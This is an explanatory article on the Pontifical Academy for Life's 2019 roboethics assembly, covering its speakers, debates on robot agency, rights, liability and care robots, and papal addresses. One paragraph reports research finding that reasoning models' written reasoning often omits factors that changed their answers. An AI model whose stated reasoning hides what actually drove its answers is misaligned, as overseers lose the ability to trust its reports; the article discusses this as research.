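# The Pontifical Academy for Life's 2019 assembly "RoboEthics: Humans, Machines and Health"

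## The Academy and how the meeting came about

The Pontifical Academy for Life is a Vatican body that studies ethical questions about human life, medicine and, in recent years, technology. From 25 to 27 February 2019 it held its general assembly on the theme "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health". Roboethics is the study of the moral questions raised by designing, making and using robots. The first two days were a public workshop where engineers who build humanoid robots spoke alongside theologians and social scientists. Pope Francis held an audience with the participants on the first morning, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019). A year later the Academy turned to artificial intelligence (AI) and proposed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles.

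The 2019 assembly is often described as the Academy's first sustained engagement with AI and robotics. Assessing that claim involves looking at what the Academy had done before and not confusing it with other Vatican bodies.

### From biomedicine to technology

John Paul II founded the Academy on 11 February 1994, at the suggestion of the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune. Its chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro, described the founding at a press conference in January 2019 (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father*, 2019). He said that biomedicine had made it possible to intervene in human life at every stage, and that someone needed to study and teach the ethics of doing so. The Academy has therefore studied genetics, the embryo and reproductive technology, ageing and disability, the care of the dying, and biotechnology in animals and plants.

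New statutes of 18 October 2016 widened the Academy's remit. Its mainly scientific task, the promotion and defence of human life, now explicitly includes respect between genders and generations and a quality of life consistent with what the statutes call an "authentic 'human ecology'". Pegoraro said the revision had made the work more interdisciplinary and had encouraged collaboration with other religious traditions. By January 2019 the Academy had 151 members: 45 ordinary, 88 corresponding, 14 "Young Academicians" and 4 honorary. They came from all five continents and included doctors, scientists, philosophers and theologians, among them a Nobel laureate in medicine.

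Technology became the main theme in October 2017, with a two-day workshop called "Accompanying Life. New Responsibilities in the Technological Era". The programme in the Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life's *Technology and bioethics, between commitment and new responsibilities* (2017) lists sessions on reproduction and "manufacturing", parenthood and the body, the myth of performance, technology and justice, and dying. These were subjects the Academy already studied, now considered in relation to technology. No session title mentions robots or AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) reproduces later remarks by Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president, who treated 2017 as the start of a sequence that continued with robotics in 2019 and AI in 2020. That is a fair history of the Academy's interest in technology,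 though the 2019 assembly still looks like the first on robots in particular.

The Vatican had already held meetings on the subject. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a separate body, held a conference on the "Power and Limitations of Artificial Intelligence" in December 2016 and a workshop on AI and democracy in March 2018. Gomes (2019) mentions both in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*, a report on a third meeting, which the same academy ran jointly with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences on 16 and 17 May 2019. That conference, on robotics, AI and humanity, took place within three months of the roboethics assembly, and its agenda included work, warfare and inequality between countries.

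### Humana communitas

Francis marked the Academy's 25th anniversary with *Humana Communitas* (Latin for "the human community"), a letter to Paglia signed on 6 January 2019 and published on 15 January. Francis (2019) wrote chiefly about the weakening of the bonds between people and between nations. He described a paradox: humanity now has the economic and technical resources to look after both the planet and its own members, but those same resources are producing "our most bitter divisions and our worst nightmares".

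Francis made two requests of the Academy based on this diagnosis. One concerned global bioethics, an approach to the ethics of life and health that includes their social and environmental causes. He reasoned that disrespect for human life comes from the structures of a society as well as from individual actions. Business strategy and the pace of technological growth affect which biomedical research gets done, where investment goes and how people treat one another, and an ethics confined to single decisions at the bedside would miss these effects. He also wanted the Academy to argue across cultures and religions and to join the debate on human rights, where he thought duties got too little attention.

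The other request was to study the technologies "described as 'emergent' and 'convergent'". These are usually nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, grouped because they increasingly act together on the human body and mind. Paglia gave this list when he presented the letter, but Francis's own list has robotics instead of cognitive science. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches moral theology and the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, explained "convergent" more bluntly to Agasso (2019). He said the technologies converge on the human being and promise people who will no longer feel, think or live as people have until now.

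Francis worried about what happens to a body that technology can modify so deeply. The changes affect a person's functions, capabilities and ways of relating to others, and they leave the body more exposed to market forces. He therefore wanted the Academy to understand the changes first and then work out how to make them serve the person. He added that the complexity of the task and the difficulty of predicting what would come next called for more discernment than usual.

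The letter mentions robotics once, as an item in a list, and does not name AI. The robotics project was already under way when Francis signed the letter. Glatz (2019), in *Robots and AI*, reported two days earlier, on 4 January, that the Academy was taking a special look at the field. Francis had also encouraged such work before the letter, which quotes his words to the Academy on 5 October 2017, the opening day of the "Accompanying Life" workshop, about an "urgent need" to study the social effects of technological development. The letter seems to have given papal backing, and a theological frame, to work in progress.

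Paglia gave other reasons in an interview with Vatican News, which the Diocesi di Cremona's *Restare umani davanti alla tecnologia* (2019) reprinted. He said that technology had so far served human beings but now risked replacing them, and he compared this danger to the damage already done to the natural environment. In February 2020 he added that the people directly concerned with these technologies had themselves invited the Academy to address them.

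### The press conference of 15 January 2019

The Academy presented the letter and the coming assembly at the same event, where the speakers were Paglia, Pegoraro, Benanti and the legal philosopher Laura Palazzani. Paglia's paraphrase of the letter was bolder than the original. He said the Pope was urging the Academy "to enter into the territories of technology", which meant observing the phenomena closely, without ready-made answers from an abstract theory, before drawing up criteria for judging them. Benanti thought the greatest danger was less AI itself than ignorance of it, with decisions left to a ruling class unprepared to make them.

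The Academy planned to cover the subject in two stages, robotics in February 2019 and AI in February 2020. Aleteia's *Ethics of robotics and AI* (2019) and Agasso both reported this at the time, but it does not appear in the official texts of the four speeches. Aleteia also reported that 14 researchers under 35 would take an active part in the debates, matching the number of the Academy's Young Academicians. According to a later notice, medische-ethiek.nl's *Pauselijke Academie voor het Leven, aankondiging*, the Academy split the subject because the two fields are distinct but closely related, and each raises enough anthropological and ethical questions to fill an assembly.

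Palazzani's speech was the most useful for placing the meeting, because she listed what other bodies had already published:

- UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) had issued an opinion on robotics ethics in 2017.
- The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, had published a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems and an opinion on the future of work, which she dated to 2018.
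- In Italy, the National Bioethics Committee and the Committee for Biosafety, Biotechnology and Life Sciences had approved a document on roboethics in 2017. The English text of her speech runs the two together as one committee; the Spanish text, in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferencia de presentación de la Carta del Santo Padre Francisco* (2019), keeps them apart.

She then summarised the themes of this international debate, including the safety and dignity of people who deal with robots, the limits of a robot's so-called autonomy, and the danger of psychological dependence on machines. She also listed the question of whether builders, designers, sellers and users should share responsibility for what a robot does, and the "robotic divide" between people with and without access to the technology.

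The Academy was therefore joining a discussion that was at least two years old, as Palazzani acknowledged. She said it aimed to identify what was specific to Catholic thought on the subject. She singled out the value and limits of human autonomy and responsibility, and the "electronic" person, a proposed legal status under which an autonomous robot could itself be liable for damage.

### The workshop and its speakers

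Carlo Casalone, a Jesuit and former cardiologist who helped organise the workshop, explained its purpose in an interview that The Catholic Register (2019) carried in late January. His concerns extended well beyond medicine. He worried that cheap automated labour might undercut emerging economies, that states might use military robots to hide their responsibility for killing, and that builders might design houses to suit machines better than people. He thought care robots could greatly help the old and infirm, but could also encourage families and societies to hand over the care of fragile people altogether. Casalone did not want a stance against technology. The Academy had invited the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds lifelike androids, including a copy of himself, so that its members could hear "what sort of vision" guides such work.

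The workshop took place in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, with simultaneous translation into four languages. The Academy's notice, which the Dutch site medische-ethiek.nl reproduced, listed three sessions. The first was on the current state of robotics, the second on the social and anthropological dimensions of robotics, and the third on robots in health care and the ethical implications. The rest of the assembly was for members only.

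The same notice named three confirmed participants: Ishiguro, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen. Of the three, only Ishiguro appears in the press reports as a speaker. An interview with him in the Catholic news agency SIR's *PRESENT FUTURE /4* (2019) series places him in the opening session, on the afternoon of 25 February. *Enthusiasm, Anxiety Percolate at Vatican Conference on Robotics and AI* (Giangravè, 2019) covers that first day and quotes two more roboticists. The Angelus News report adds three speakers from theology, university administration and the social sciences. The University of Malta (2019) gives the title of a keynote address by one of them, Emmanuel Agius, as "Robotics: New Challenges and Opportunities for Catholic Theology".

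Woopen was certainly at the Vatican. Copestake's BBC report on the meeting, *How Pope Francis could shape the future of robotics*, quotes her at length but does not mention a talk. None of these reports mentions Floridi. His name is on the programme of the 2020 assembly, in a copy from the Fundación Pablo VI, so it would be easy to place him at the 2019 assembly by mistake.

| Name | Role | Named in the notice | Reported as speaking |
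|---|---|---|---|
| Vincenzo Paglia | President of the Academy | No | Yes, opening address (Giangravè) |
| Hiroshi Ishiguro | Director, Intelligent Robotics Laboratory, Osaka University | Yes | Yes (Giangravè, Copestake, SIR) |
| Aude Billard | Swiss robotics engineer | No | Yes (Giangravè) |
| Roberto Cingolani | Scientific director of a research institute in Genoa | No | Yes (Giangravè) |
| Emmanuel Agius | Dean of theology, University of Malta; EGE member | No | Yes (University of Malta, Angelus News) |
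| Peter J. Opio | Vice chancellor of a management university in Kigali, Rwanda | No | Yes (Angelus News) |
| Marita Carballo | President, Argentina's National Academy of Moral and Political Sciences | No | Yes (Angelus News) |
| Christiane Woopen | Chair of the EGE; professor at Cologne | Yes | Present, no talk reported (Copestake) |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, Oxford | Yes | No |

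Angelus News counted a dozen speakers, so about five are missing from this list. Benanti may be one of them, but his public conversation with Ishiguro took place elsewhere in Rome, at La Sapienza University. Pliniana published the proceedings. A bookseller's entry for the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Robo-Ethics Humans Machines and Health* (2020) dates them to November 2020, but it has an extract from Paglia's address instead of a table of contents. Only one chapter has a separate record, Agius (2019), in *Challenges and opportunities of robotics to catholic theological reflection*, at pages 115 to 139.

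Two of the nine people on the partial list, Woopen and Agius, belonged to the European group whose statement Palazzani had cited in January, so the Academy heard directly from people involved in that debate. Giangravè put the audience at more than 400, so most of them cannot have been members of the Academy.

### The complaint about neglected subjects

On the day the robotics assembly opened, Conti (2019) told Paglia in an interview for the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that some people were accusing the Academy of setting aside its "traditional" subjects, abortion and euthanasia. Conti did not say who they were.

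Paglia answered that the exact opposite was true. New technologies raise the question of what human life means, he said, and the answer bears directly on the old subjects. He argued that research into pregnancy makes abortion more scandalous because it shows how many relationships an unborn child already has, beginning with the father. On euthanasia, he said the task is to help the work of life and not the "dirty work" of death, because a death also belongs to those close to the person who dies. He based both arguments on the view in *Humana communitas* that life is a web of relationships and not an abstract universal.

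This is a good answer to anyone who suspected a change of doctrine. Francis's letter supports it, since he praised the Academy for condemning abortion and euthanasia as "extremely grave evils" and wrote that these efforts must continue. It is a weaker answer to a complaint about time and attention, because the Academy had just devoted two consecutive assemblies to machines. But judging by their titles, the assemblies before the turn to technology had not been about abortion or euthanasia either. The published proceedings for 2014 are on ageing and disability, for 2015 on palliative care and assistance to the elderly, and for 2016 on the virtues in the ethics of life.

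## What the speakers disagreed about

The speakers had different ideas of what a robot is, which led to much of their disagreement about bodies, morality, rights and care.

### Four ideas of a robot

Ishiguro thinks of a robot as a companion. Giangravè quotes his aim of "a human-robot symbiotic society" and his hope for a compassionate robot that could easily pass the Turing test, so that people would take it for a human being. In AgenSIR's *Robotics. Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2019), an interview given on the margins of the workshop, he said that the human mind exists to understand and deal with other humans, so a robot should resemble one as closely as possible. He also uses androids in research, comparing them with people to learn about people. His own double, the Geminoid, is closer to a puppet than a companion, since a person speaks through it by remote control.

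By his account, the Vatican did not object in principle to humanlike machines. He told AgenSIR that when Honda began work on its Asimo humanoid, the company asked the Vatican for its opinion and was told "Why not?" In Giangravè's version, Ishiguro asked the question himself and got the same answer.

Billard, whose robots catch objects in flight, sees robots as tools and compared their arrival to that of the washing machine. "For centuries, we have treated humans like machines," she said, and robots can take over the dull, repetitive jobs. She called their ability to store enormous amounts of information a possible flaw, because part of intelligence is knowing what to discard. People therefore have to teach robots, and learn how to teach them. She showed videos of robots struggling to stand up, and said that if robots ever hurt people, it will be "because of us".

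Cingolani suggested that robots may be a "new species" and hypothesized that millions of them could share one collective intelligence. His other statements suggest something milder than a forecast of rivals. The publisher of a book by Cingolani describes the "other species" as an attempt to understand and imitate billions of years of evolution, and one chapter's title is a question about whether the species would be ethically responsible. LabParlamento, an Italian policy site, reported his view that robots should be human-centred, at people's service and beside them. At the Vatican he asked the audience not to fear what they did not understand.

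Benanti complained at the January press conference that developers had always presented AI's successes as victories over people, which suggests an evolutionary contest that one side must lose. In the text the Holy See Press Office published, he said engineers had built these machines to create a new symbiosis, which he wrote as "(homo + machina) sapiens". Ishiguro also talks of symbiosis, but he means two kinds of being living side by side, while Benanti means people and their artefacts working as one system. For Benanti, the ethical problem is how to check the machine's part when there is little time to decide.

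### The body

Copestake quotes Ishiguro as saying that the "ultimate aim of human evolution is immortality", which people would reach by replacing flesh and bone with inorganic material. Ishiguro argued that something may happen to the Earth or the Sun that forces people to live in space, where inorganic bodies would do better than organic ones. He also mused about replacing the brain with a computer.

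The reports give different dates. The BBC reports that he predicted humans will no longer be recognisable as flesh and blood in 10,000 years, and Copestake (2019) repeats that figure in a longer Portuguese version. Giangravè, writing for the Catholic news site Crux, reports that he asked what will happen in 100,000 years. These may be two separate remarks. Astronomers expect a brightening Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Either period is short by comparison, so the Sun is a weak reason to hurry, and a sudden catastrophe on Earth would be a better one.

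Paglia called this "a terrible dream". He said that body and soul cannot be divided, and that people love, embrace and communicate through the body. In *Roboethics?*, the text of his opening address, he had already warned against selling our souls for bodily immortality, because bodies without souls would be "horrible monsters". He also said cognitive science shows that human mental functions depend on a human body.

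Ishiguro's argument shows at most that durable bodies would be useful in space. It does not show that the same person would still exist after the replacement, which Paglia denies. But Paglia's claim that a human being without a human body is "impossible" is too strong, because Catholic teaching holds that the soul survives death, apart from the body, until the resurrection. He could more defensibly say that such a human being is incomplete. He would still need to explain how much replacement is too much, since nobody thinks an artificial hip makes someone less of a person.

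If surgeons could replace brain tissue bit by bit, they could settle part of this disagreement by checking whether memory and character survived. They still could not tell whether the same person had survived, because a good copy would give the same answers. That depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which more engineering will not decide. Ishiguro has kept to his view. Nunc's *Hiroshi Ishiguro’s vision on robotics and artificial intelligence* (2023) records him describing the symbiotic society, free of the limits of body and brain, at the Catholic University in Milan.

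### Moral agency

Moral agency is the capacity to act on intentions and reasons in a way that makes one answerable for the act. Agius denied that robots have it. The argument that Agius, in *New Challenges and Opportunities for Catholic Theological Reflection*, gives comes from Catholic moral theology and runs roughly as follows:

1. People become moral agents through free actions and deliberate decisions taken in conscience.
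2. An act is morally good only if its object (what the person does), its intention and its circumstances are all good.
3. A robot's activity originates in the work of its designers and programmers and in the learning it has gone through, and its goals are built into its algorithms. It therefore has no intention of its own, however intelligently it behaves.
4. Without an intention there is no moral act, so there is no point in assessing the object or the circumstances.
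5. The robot's activity has no moral worth. Only the conduct of its designers and programmers belongs to morality.

On this account, a care robot that gives a patient the wrong dose causes harm but does not act immorally. Agius added that a robot can never become virtuous, because people acquire virtues by repeating free acts.

The conclusion follows if step 3 is true, but step 3 is the weak one. In it, Agius argues that a robot has no intentions of its own because its goals came from somewhere else. People's goals also come from somewhere else, including their genes and their parents, and we do not usually conclude that their intentions belong to their parents. Agius needs a further difference between people and robots, such as consciousness or free will, and he asserts both. But then his argument depends on those differences, and the origin of the robot's goals adds little. He also wavers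 between "never" and "not yet", since he reports that most scholars of machine ethics think robots are "still far from" being ethical agents comparable to humans.

When asked whether someone could program ethics into a robot, Opio said no. According to Angelus News, he argued that a robot can never reach a "deliberative process" because it is limited to its algorithms. Ishiguro, by contrast, thought that robots need an ethical code just as people do, and that theirs would be simpler because robots are less complex. The two may have been answering different questions, since a robot could reliably follow an embedded code without being answerable for anything. In the talk *CLOTH manIpulation Learning from Demonstrations*, the roboticist Torras (2018) separates human ethics applied to robotics from codes of ethics embedded in robots.

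Opio's claim about deliberation now looks wrong as a claim about what machines can do. Many AI systems of 2025 and 2026, though they are algorithms, write out their reasoning before they act. They compare options, notice objections and change their answers, including on moral questions. It is less clear whether they have intentions, because the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25% of the time, and in that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. This makes fluent deliberation poor evidence of intentions, but it does not prove that the models have none, since people also misreport their reasons.

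Better evidence would be a system whose stated reasons can be shown to cause its actions and whose aims stay stable across very different situations. Researchers can test for both, but the results would not settle whether the system deserves blame, and they would not convince someone who thinks blame requires consciousness.

Denying that robots are agents also leaves open who is responsible for what they do. Agius accepted this, writing that as robots become more autonomous, none of the parties involved may be the ultimate source of an action, which dilutes responsibility altogether. This is hard to reconcile with step 5, which makes designers and programmers responsible. Agius told AgenSIR that it was essential to be able to trace everything a robot had done or failed to do.

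The problem is most serious with weapons. Agius argued that a more precise weapon does not make anyone better at telling a legitimate target from an illegitimate one, and he asked whether people may delegate killing to a machine at all. Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), answered that question in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech of 30 October 2026 to a meeting that the Academy organised. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control, and he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

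### Rights and liability

Ishiguro told the BBC that once a robot is a partner or a friend, people will want to protect it and will give robots some kind of right, "as we give a kind of right to the animals". Woopen disagreed, citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. She said that rights such as dignity and autonomy belong to human beings, and she did not think people should grant technical artefacts the same freedom as humans.

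Ishiguro's claim is plausible as a prediction, since people do get attached to machines, but it doesn't establish that robots are owed anything. The usual reason for protecting animals is that they can suffer, and this covers animals that nobody is fond of. Ishiguro would have to show that robots can suffer too, and he told AgenSIR that he could not say whether androids would ever have feelings. An android can mimic pain, he said, but we know nothing about deeper emotions.

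Woopen's reply is stronger on the law than on the ethics. A charter written for humans shows whom the law protects now, and the law already gives some rights to companies, which have no dignity to protect. She also asked how anyone would decide whether a robot that behaved exactly like a human had a soul. She meant this as a warning about blurring the line between people and machines, but it also gives her less reason to be confident, because if behaviour cannot show that a robot has an inner life, it is also hard to show that the robot lacks one.

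Electronic personhood is a narrower proposal, mainly about who pays for damage. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of this kind for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Benanti explained the dispute to Agasso in January 2019. Supporters wanted robots to have legal personality so that they could carry insurance, and the insurer would compensate anyone a robot harmed. Critics replied that this would release producers from responsibility and leave the whole burden on users. Benanti compared the idea to insuring a car against brake failure, when one might expect the seller to guarantee the brakes.

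Benanti thought legal personality for robots appealed to the West especially as a way to escape responsibility for what machines decide. Suppose a robot in a nursing home drops a patient because of a faulty joint. If the manufacturer is liable, it pays, and it has a reason to fix the joint. If the robot is liable, the money has to come from an insurance fund, because a robot has no earnings. If the nursing home pays the premiums, it is paying for the manufacturer's mistake, which is Benanti's objection. If the manufacturer pays them, most of the objection disappears, and the patient gets compensation without having to prove whose fault it was. But compulsory insurance could achieve that without making the robot a person, as it already does for cars. Personhood therefore seems to add little except a way for someone to avoid liability.

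The EU did not adopt the proposal. Agius noted that it was widely criticised, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded, in a resolution on civil liability for AI, that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 instead treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for defective AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

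People are again debating the wider question of rights, now mostly for AI systems without bodies. In an October 2026 speech, Leo XIV said that machines are tools and not persons. Quoting his encyclical (a formal papal letter) *Magnifica humanitas*, he said that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He argued that giving them rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who are harmed to face "a faceless entity". *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the English text quoted here. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who took part in the meeting, endorsed all of these points.

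Leo makes essentially the same point about responsibility as Benanti. It is a good argument against legal personhood for AI systems, but a weaker one against giving them any protection at all. The law can forbid cruelty to dogs and still make owners pay when their dogs bite, so a ban on mistreating AI systems need not free their makers from liability for the harm those systems cause.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) dispute the confident claim that AI systems feel nothing. They see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will have interests because they pursue goals of their own. Given this uncertainty, they want companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. They do not claim that any current system is conscious. Settling the matter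 would require an accepted theory of which physical processes produce experience, and none exists. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because developers train it on human writing about feelings and can also train it to deny having any.

### Care

Ishiguro based his case for care robots on Japan's shrinking population. He said it will halve within 50 years, and that there are too few immigrants to make up the difference because foreigners find it hard to live there. He called this "the main reason why we are so crazy for creating robots". The problem is real, but he overstated it. In 2017 the Japanese government projected that the population would fall from 127 million in 2015 to 88 million in 2065, a drop of about 30%. He also treated low immigration as a fact about Japanese culture, when it is partly the result of a policy that Japan could change.

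None of his critics wanted to keep robots out of care. Paglia told Conti that robots help some elderly and severely disabled people to manage for themselves, though no machine could replace personal relationships or the bond between doctor and patient. Agius welcomed robots for strenuous and routine tasks, and for stimulating the minds of people with dementia, but he rejected the idea of "artificial care" or "artificial empathy". In his view, care is the exercise of human virtues in a relationship with a vulnerable person, and a robot cannot provide it because it cannot share feelings. He also shared Casalone's concern about society handing the care of old people over to robots. Yet in the same paper he credits robot caregivers with saving the elderly from "lives of loneliness", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument.

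Carballo, a sociologist, made a claim that is easier to test. She said that a robot cannot replace eye contact or a hug, and that looking to one for emotional satisfaction may only make people more isolated. Angelus News reports no data behind this, and the figures she gave elsewhere are about opinions. In AgenSIR's *Robots and artificial intelligence. How do the world's citizens view them?* (2019), she said that around 70% of people worldwide see benefits in the current technological revolution. In a survey of 18 Latin American countries, 36% were doubtful about or opposed to robots, drones, self-driving cars and body sensors. People accept robots more readily as assistants to doctors than as replacements, which matches the theologians' view but does not show that they are right about the effects.

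A good trial of a care robot existed by 2019. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned each facility to Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, to the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or to usual care. Residents with a seal had 15 minutes alone with it, three times a week for ten weeks. On video, those with the working robot showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, but agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ between the groups. The working robot did better than the switched-off one only at holding residents' attention and getting them to talk. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

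The evidence on loneliness comes mostly from AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship. Surveys that find heavier users lonelier do not show that Carballo was right, because lonely people have more reason to use a companion. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Another study found reductions in loneliness over a week.

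This is some evidence against Carballo, but a week is short, and she worried about what happens when machines replace people over years. A trial could test this by giving some care-home residents a robot for a year or more and counting how often their families and the staff still came to see them.

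## Pope Francis's address and the Academy's position

Pope Francis received the participants at 11.20 a.m. on 25 February, according to the Holy See Press Office, a few hours before the workshop's first session. He spoke before Ishiguro and the other roboticists, but he took a position on the question behind most of their disagreements, which is whether a machine could ever know and act as people do.

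### Technology and the people who use it

Francis (2019) began *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to participants in the Plenary Assembly* by returning to the paradox in *Humana communitas* that conflicts and inequality were growing even as technical capacity increased. This was partly right in 2019. The number of armed conflicts had risen during the 2010s, and incomes had become more unequal inside many countries, including the United States and India. But income inequality among all the world's people had fallen since the 1990s, mainly because China and India grew richer. Francis did not show that technology caused any of this, but he needed only the weaker point that more capability does not by itself produce fairness.

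Francis explained that a system built on efficiency cannot answer people's deepest questions but still imposes its logic on everyone who uses it. In the official English text he adds, confusingly, that the possibility of doing something may obscure "both the person who does, and the person doing it". This makes better sense in the Portuguese version of a report by Agasso (2019), where he says that the power to do a thing can hide who is doing it and why.

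Still, Francis was not hostile to technology, which he called a product of human ingenuity and "a specifically human mode of inhabiting the world". If machines are a human product rather than an alien force, people remain responsible for what they build and how they use it.

Francis then gave his main warning, that people may hand human life over to the logic of devices, which then decide what it is worth, instead of using tools to care for it. He said that the machine would end up guiding the human being. The official English text has "giving life to the logic of the devices", which sounds as if people were bringing the machines to life, but the Italian text from the Holy See Press Office (2019) uses *consegnare*, to hand over.

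He gave no example, but one would be a hospital program that chooses which patients get extra care by ranking them on what their treatment cost last year, because cost is easy to measure. Patients who could not afford treatment would have low costs, so the program would rank them as healthy. Staff who followed the ranking would treat poor patients as if they mattered less, even though nobody at the hospital had decided that they did. An auditor could discover this by comparing the ranking with the patients' actual health, so this part of the warning can be checked case by case.

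### Common ground with non-believers

After discussing the damage that indiscriminate use of technology has done to the planet, Francis turned to global bioethics and repeated his letter's requests on dialogue between cultures and on human rights and duties. The aim was to find practical criteria that people of every culture could share and that national and international decision-makers could use. He connected this with natural law, which holds that reason can discover basic moral rules without revelation.

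These are requests, so they should be judged by whether anyone can carry them out. Natural law is less neutral as common ground than it sounds, because the Church also bases its teaching against contraception on it, and most non-believers reject that teaching. General principles for AI seem to have been easier to agree on. The Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) that by October 2026 Leo XIV thought the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that would put such principles into practice.

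### The name "artificial intelligence"

Francis said the name "artificial intelligence" was effective but might mislead. He said machines usefully perform servile tasks, the original meaning of "robot", but their "functional automatisms remain qualitatively distant from the human prerogatives of knowledge and action". He thought people were already too quick to credit "intelligent machines" with human capacities, and that technology was remaking people when they should be humanising it.

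The name "artificial intelligence" can be defended on the grounds that its original meaning was modest. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a later Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition from the 1950s: making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. That definition covers only behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. The note keeps the name as a technical term. Francis objects to what people take the name to imply, and researchers can measure that. They could describe the same program to one group as AI and to another as statistical software, then see which group trusts it more.

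Francis concluded from the difference between machines and people that machines can "therefore" become socially dangerous. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine that understood as much as a person does could also be dangerous, as people are. He probably meant that machines become dangerous when people mistake them for something that understands, and so hand decisions over to them.

Francis also said that "we need to understand better" what intelligence, emotion and moral autonomy mean in this context. In the next sentence he said that devices simulating human capabilities are "devoid of human quality". That claim would be more convincing if those terms were already better understood.

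### Consciousness and the renewal of theology

Near the end, Francis turned from machines to the human mind. He argued that anyone who tries to explain all human thought and feeling as the functional sum of physical parts fails to account for experience and consciousness. He supported this with a principle from his 2013 exhortation *Evangelii gaudium*, that the whole is superior to the parts. Merlo's *Pope on artificial intelligence*, the Vatican News report of the same day, instead describes him as saying that machines cannot take experience or conscience into consideration, but Francis was talking about how to explain people.

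Francis wanted theologians to take brain science into account. He said that nobody can deduce metaphysics from empirical data, but that theologians can still learn from the data, as they always have. He warned against an "anachronistic conceptual apparatus" that was inadequate for changing ideas of nature and artifice, conditioning and freedom, and means and ends. He cited *Optatam totius*, the Second Vatican Council's decree on training priests, which called for the renewal of theological studies. Asking theologians to update their concepts was perhaps his boldest request, and it makes his own conclusions about machines look more provisional, since they depend on the distinction between nature and artifice.

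### Paglia's opening address

Paglia published two welcome speeches. *Pontifical Academy for Life, XXV Annual Meeting, opening address* (2019) marked the Academy's anniversary. *Roboethics?* introduced the discussion of robots and is the closest to a statement of the Academy's own position.

In it, Paglia explained how people come to give up decisions. Digital systems turn the world into numbers and calculate with them. As these systems become more precise and reliable than human perception and reasoning, people can let them evaluate and decide. Those who began by using a tool then drift into "voluntary compliance with automatic procedures".

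The word "voluntary" is important. A doctor who overrules a program that is nearly always right will usually be wrong, and she may have to justify her decision to a lawyer. After a while she stops overruling it, even though nobody has told her to.

Paglia also thought the new technologies were dangerous because people cannot see them. He described them as relationships and the results of calculations, "not large and impressive machines," and said the devices connect with each other before they connect people. For example, someone who is refused a loan may not know that a program was involved, and so has no reason to challenge it. This concern fits software better than robots, which people can see.

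His remedy was a "new alliance between humanism and technology", which he said technologists were asking for. Humanists would contribute what people have learned about being human and passed down, though he admitted that their inherited categories were "no longer adequate". This was more a hope than a plan, since he named no partners and did not say who would decide when humanists and engineers disagreed. He also said that "we will reason with other humans, about machines and not with machines". That prediction has failed, because millions of people now reason with chatbots every day, but the statement could still work as a rule about who has the final say.

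Francis and Paglia both saw technology as a human product, feared that users would end up serving their tools, and objected to machines setting the standard for whether a life is worth caring for. Both wanted new concepts and an alliance with scientists, which Francis called an "ethical alliance in favour of human life". But Francis gave more space to inequality, the planet and human rights, while Paglia concentrated on data and decisions. Paglia's language was also more religious than the Pope's in places, as when he quoted the Letter to the Ephesians on struggling against "evil spirits in the heavens".

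Francis and Paglia also gave different reasons why people defer to machines, though neither remarked on the difference. Francis thought people overrate machines, in which case better education and a more modest name for AI would help. Paglia thought people defer because machines really are more reliable than humans. Education could then make things worse, because well-informed people would have good reason to defer, and the remedy would have to be a rule that reserves certain decisions for people even if those decisions are less accurate. Each explanation is probably true of some systems, but Paglia's becomes more important as AI improves.

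### Is the difference one of kind?

Francis asserted that machine functions differ in kind from human knowledge and action, but he hardly argued for it. The Vatican note of 2025 supplies more of the argument. At its strongest, it goes something like this:

1. When people call a machine intelligent, they mean that it produces appropriate responses, however it produces them.
2. An appropriate response is not yet knowledge. Someone who knows that fire burns has a body that fire can hurt, has learned the meaning of the word in a life among other people, and cares whether the statement is true.
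3. Action in the full sense likewise requires someone who chooses an aim and answers for it.
4. Better responses add none of these things, so a better machine is only a better imitation.

According to the note, a future artificial general intelligence (a system able to do any intellectual task a person can) would "still remain functional in nature" even if it appeared truly intelligent.

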